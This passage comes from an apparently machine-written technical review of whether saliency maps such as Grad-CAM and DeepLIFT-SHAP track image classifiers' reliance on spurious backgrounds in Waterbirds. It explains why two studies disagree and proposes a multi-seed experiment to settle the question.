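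Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans, but not on Waterbirds. In the images they used, the same body part appears in roughly the same place. OSCAR requires this alignment, but the pasted birds in Waterbirds are not aligned, so the same region may contain a wing in one image and a lake in another. Defining regions by their distance from the bird mask might solve this problem.

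Ranking also discards the size of the values. If a bird region has the value 4 and a water region 3, cutting the water's value to 1.5 leaves their order unchanged. OSCAR may therefore be better at detecting that a model uses a shortcut than at measuring how far the model's reliance on it has fallen.

### Why the two main studies disagree

Serianni and colleagues found that map scores fell when worst-group accuracy fell, while Chang and colleagues found almost no relation between map scores and accuracy. The studies differ in several ways.

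| | Serianni and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Share of matching training images, 50% to 100% | Additions to ordinary training, at 95% matching |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Variant of ResNet-50 |
| Map | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT-SHAP |
| Score | Attention-IoU | Precision-recall area |
| Training runs per setting | 20 | 3 |
| Range of accuracy | 21% to 81%, worst group | 69% to 91%, all conflicting images |

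One explanation is that training methods change maps for reasons unrelated to background reliance. Write $S$ for the share of heat on the background and $R$ for the model's measured background reliance, and suppose that

$$S = a_{\text{method}} + b\,R.$$

The slope $b$ is the map's sensitivity to reliance, and the offset $a_{\text{method}}$ is the training method's other effects on the heat. Serianni and colleagues trained every model in the same way, so the offset stayed the same and the slope was visible. Chang and colleagues compared methods whose offsets probably differ. For example, training on altered backgrounds may also improve bird recognition, which would draw heat to the bird. If the offsets vary more than $bR$ does, the overall relation between heat and reliance can disappear even though the maps respond to reliance.

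Other results support this explanation. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* compared models that varied in architecture and training method, and Grad-CAM also missed large differences in their background sensitivity. Grad-CAM can therefore fail much as DeepLIFT-SHAP does when models differ in more than their data. Achara and colleagues varied only the data, and when they applied a version of LRP to a vision transformer, they found trends similar to those from Grad-CAM.

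The type of map probably matters too. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal and shortcut-trained models that differed only in their training data, but found little difference between the models' gradient-based maps.

The range of models also matters, because noise can hide a small change in reliance. With blond hair and gender on CelebA, for example, Serianni and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation in the training data from 0.5 to 0.1 and found no change in how much the two attributes' Grad-CAM maps overlapped. Achara and colleagues, also using Grad-CAM, varied the training correlation from 0.99 to below 0.3 and found a large change in partial correlation. The two studies also used different scores, and a simple correlation between the two models' profiles, which is closer to Serianni and colleagues' overlap score, changed less than the partial correlation.

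The choice of models can reverse the direction of a result. Across the six models in Chang and colleagues' main Waterbirds comparison, a higher bird score on conflicting images goes with a *larger* accuracy gap between matching and conflicting images (a correlation of 0.59). Without the two models that had only the saliency penalty, the correlation is −0.15, which is in the expected direction but negligible.

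The evidence suggests that the studies' results differ mainly because the researchers varied different things, though the wider range of models in the first study probably contributed. No one has tested the effect of the map and the score on the same Waterbirds models. Computing Grad-CAM maps and Attention-IoU for Chang and colleagues' networks would test it directly.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would train ResNet-50 networks on the standard 95% data with ERM, group reweighting and group DRO, using about 20 random seeds for each. Refitting the last layer of every ERM network would add a fourth set. The test needs many seeds because Attention-IoU varied between identical training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.03. With that standard deviation, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.01 with 20 runs each and 0.025 with three. Group DRO models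 often regain background reliance when trained for too long, so the test should also include early and late checkpoints. Each method would then contribute models with a range of reliance.

Researchers would measure each model's background reliance, $R$, by placing the same birds on several land and water scenes. They would average, over all images, the effect that swapping the scene has on the difference between the two logits, then divide this by the average effect of swapping the bird.

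The maps would include Grad-CAM, its signed version and DeepLIFT-SHAP, each with several scores and a chance baseline. For the class-specific maps, researchers would explain both the predicted and the true class. They would fit the equation for $S$ separately for each of the four groups and each explained class, because averaging them could hide opposite trends.

If $b$ is clearly positive and the four offsets are nearly equal, people can use the maps to compare training methods. If $b$ is positive but the offsets differ by as much as the change from ERM to group DRO, people can use the maps to track one method under different conditions, but not to compare it with another. If $b$ is close to zero, the maps are unsuitable for either purpose. A stricter test would fit the equation without the group DRO models, then predict those models' reliance from their maps.

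No published study appears to have run this full test on Waterbirds, though a less well-known one may exist. The closest precedent is Chang and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet-9, which measured map scores and the effect of swapping backgrounds. Across the five models with both measurements, lower reliance on the background goes with a higher foreground score, but R² is 0.16, and five models are too few to distinguish this correlation from no relation.

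*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* offers another way to measure reliance. With $a_{bg}$ and $a_{fg}$ for a model's accuracy when noise covers the background or the object, and $\bar a$ for their average, it defines relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The denominator adjusts for overall tolerance to noise so that models can be compared. A version for single images uses the probability of the true class instead of accuracy, so researchers could compare it with each image's saliency map. On Waterbirds, however, a noisy lake may still be recognisable as a lake, so swapping the scene is the better measure. Kirichenko and colleagues' version of the dataset stores birds and scenes separately, so it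 already has the images needed for these swaps.
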